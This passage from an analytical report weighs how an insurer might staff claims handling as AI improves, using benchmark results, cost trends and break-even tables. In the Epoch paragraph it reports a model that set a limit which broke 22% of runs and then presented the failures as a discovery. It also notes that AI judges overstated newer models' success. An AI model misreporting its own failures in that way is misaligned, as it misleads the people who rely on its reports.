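The 41.3% figure doesn't apply to a handler's week. Freelance work is unusually easy to hand over, unlike a disputed claim. The projects also include a lot of design and video, which may be harder for AI than filling in forms. The index gives no credit for a nearly finished project, even if a person could complete it in ten minutes.

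On these projects, AI succeeded about as often with work that took the professional many hours as with quick work, which should worry firms that count on long tasks to protect jobs. Anthropic's January report found in its usage records that AI succeeded less often on longer tasks, so the pattern probably depends on the kind of work.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one trial experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Only basic chart-making had passed earlier, and Epoch now partly automates it.

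Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models. None met the employee standard, including the one that had just scored 41.3% on freelance projects. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, finds the same model close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer. But he adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, and that computer work is only one of many tasks in most jobs. If the remaining mistakes are subtler, each may take a handler longer to find.

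### What falling prices change

AI is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, with the rate slowing from 75-fold just after a model first reached a score to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

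Even a 13-fold fall in price would save the insurer little directly. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes. A claim that requires reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000 would cost 24 cents, or $12,000 a year for 50,000 claims. If the model's reasoning and repeated attempts raised that tenfold, the bill would be $120,000, a third of the $360,000 a year that the handlers' checking costs.

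The insurer gains more if it uses cheap AI to reduce the checking, for example by having a second model review each decision. It may not need the newest model for this. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

### Whether partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last for many tasks, while others see it as a short transition. Silicon Continent quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as telling the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months. Garicano expects even cautious fields to stop supervising AI eventually, unless the law requires a person to be involved. But he doubts that this will eliminate jobs made of many connected tasks.

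Li and colleagues estimate costs with current technology and prices. Steeply rising costs make a firm stop short of full automation today, but that stopping point moves if the whole cost falls. The insurer can see this by recalculating the yearly gain from automating cover checks for its 40 handlers, keeping the fixed cost at $100,000.

| Hours saved per handler each week | Gain now | If the whole accuracy cost falls 13-fold | If only half of it falls 13-fold |
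|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | $60,000 | $78,000 | $69,000 |
| 5 of 8 | $120,000 | $194,000 | $157,000 |
| 7 of 8 | $40,000 | $298,000 | $169,000 |
| 8 of 8 | −$420,000 | $318,000 | −$51,000 |

If all of the cost of accuracy is computing, one year at Epoch's rate makes full automation the best choice. If half of that cost is staff time, spent writing instructions and testing them on old claims, the insurer automates more but still leaves an hour of work a week to people.

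How long partial automation lasts in a role therefore depends on what it takes to remove the last mistakes. In data entry, most mistakes are misread digits, which a better or cheaper model will probably remove. In cover checks, many come from unusual clauses in old policies, and somebody has to find each clause and write an instruction for it, so partial automation should last longer there. It should also last wherever a person has to answer for the result.

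Li and colleagues also assign no value to AI accuracy above the human level, though they suggest adding this to their model. An insurer whose claims handlers often misread policies would gain from an AI that doesn't, so full automation would be more attractive than the model implies.

### How better AI changes the insurer's plan

Better AI can free more hours, but it can also change what those hours are worth. If it tells handlers which customers are about to leave, each call earns more. If it makes the calls itself, or if rival insurers offer the same service, a handler's call earns less. The break-even formula gives a different answer in each case:

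| What changes | Break-even share | Posts to end, out of the original 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 8 |
| AI frees 75% of the team's time instead of 60% | 40% | 14 |
| AI helps with the new work, and the first freed hour is worth 2.0 times its cost | 60% | 0 |
| AI does some of the new work, and the first freed hour is worth 1.2 times its cost | 20% | 16 |

In the last case, redesign gains only $7,200 per handler over three years compared with cutting every freed post, so an insurer that has not yet spent the $10,000 a head should not start the redesign. One that has already spent it can't get the money back and should compare only future costs and gains. For the original team of 40, using the first 20% of the time is still worth $288,000 more than cutting it, so the redesigned role can continue with fewer people in it.

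### The value of waiting

That leaves the insurer with eight more posts than it needs, but the value of the new work might recover. Ending a post and refilling it later would cost $50,000.

These costs create a range in which the insurer should do nothing. It should end an occupied post only if the work over three years is worth less than 0.8 times its cost, and fill an empty one only if the work is worth more than 1.11 times its cost. If the work is worth 0.9 times its cost, the insurer should keep an existing post but not recreate one it has cut, so a cut made during a temporary dip in the work's value tends to become permanent.

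The table compares three ways of dealing with the eight posts over three years. The first freed hour stays at 1.2 times its cost in the first column of figures and returns to 1.6 times after a year in the second. The figures are based on four handlers leaving each year and exclude the ordinary cost of replacing them.

| Plan for the eight posts | Value stays low | Value recovers |
|---|---|---|
| End all eight now | $1.20m | $1.20m |
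| Keep all eight for a year, then decide | $1.01m | $1.25m |
| Stop replacing people who leave, and review after a year | $1.28m | $1.36m |

Keeping everyone for a year beats immediate redundancies only if the chance that the value recovers is above 80%. Leaving vacancies unfilled does best whether the value recovers or stays low, because the insurer pays no severance and can stop after four posts if the value recovers. But this depends on enough people leaving. If only two leave each year, the plan brings in $1.13 million when the value stays low, slightly less than ending the posts now.

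### When to look again

The insurer should set its triggers before the results come in, as it did for the trial.

| What to measure again | How often | What should reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hours AI frees, after checking | Twice a year, and after a change of model | A change of five points, or two posts |
| Mistakes in the AI's cover decisions | Twice a year, and after a change of model | Fewer than one in 280 claims |
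| Earnings from the last hour of new work | Every quarter | Two quarters in a row below $23, or 0.8 times the hour's cost |
| Number of people leaving | Every quarter | Too few to reach the planned team size |
| Cost of running the AI | Every quarter | A change of $60,000 a year, the cost of one post |
| Tasks left in each role | Once a year | Only one task that AI can't do |
| Law and regulators' rules | When they change | A new duty to involve a person, or the end of one |

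A new model or a record benchmark score is a reason for the insurer to rerun its tests, but the staffing plan should change only if the insurer's own figures change. Each round of tests should include recent claims, because policies change and AI companies sometimes train models to score well on popular tests.

People should grade the results. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index agreed with human judges on average for the older models it was tuned on. But for two newer models, it gave success rates of about 18% and 19%, when people had found 6% and 8%. An insurer that relied on such a judge could stop checking refusals while its AI was still well short of the autonomy threshold.
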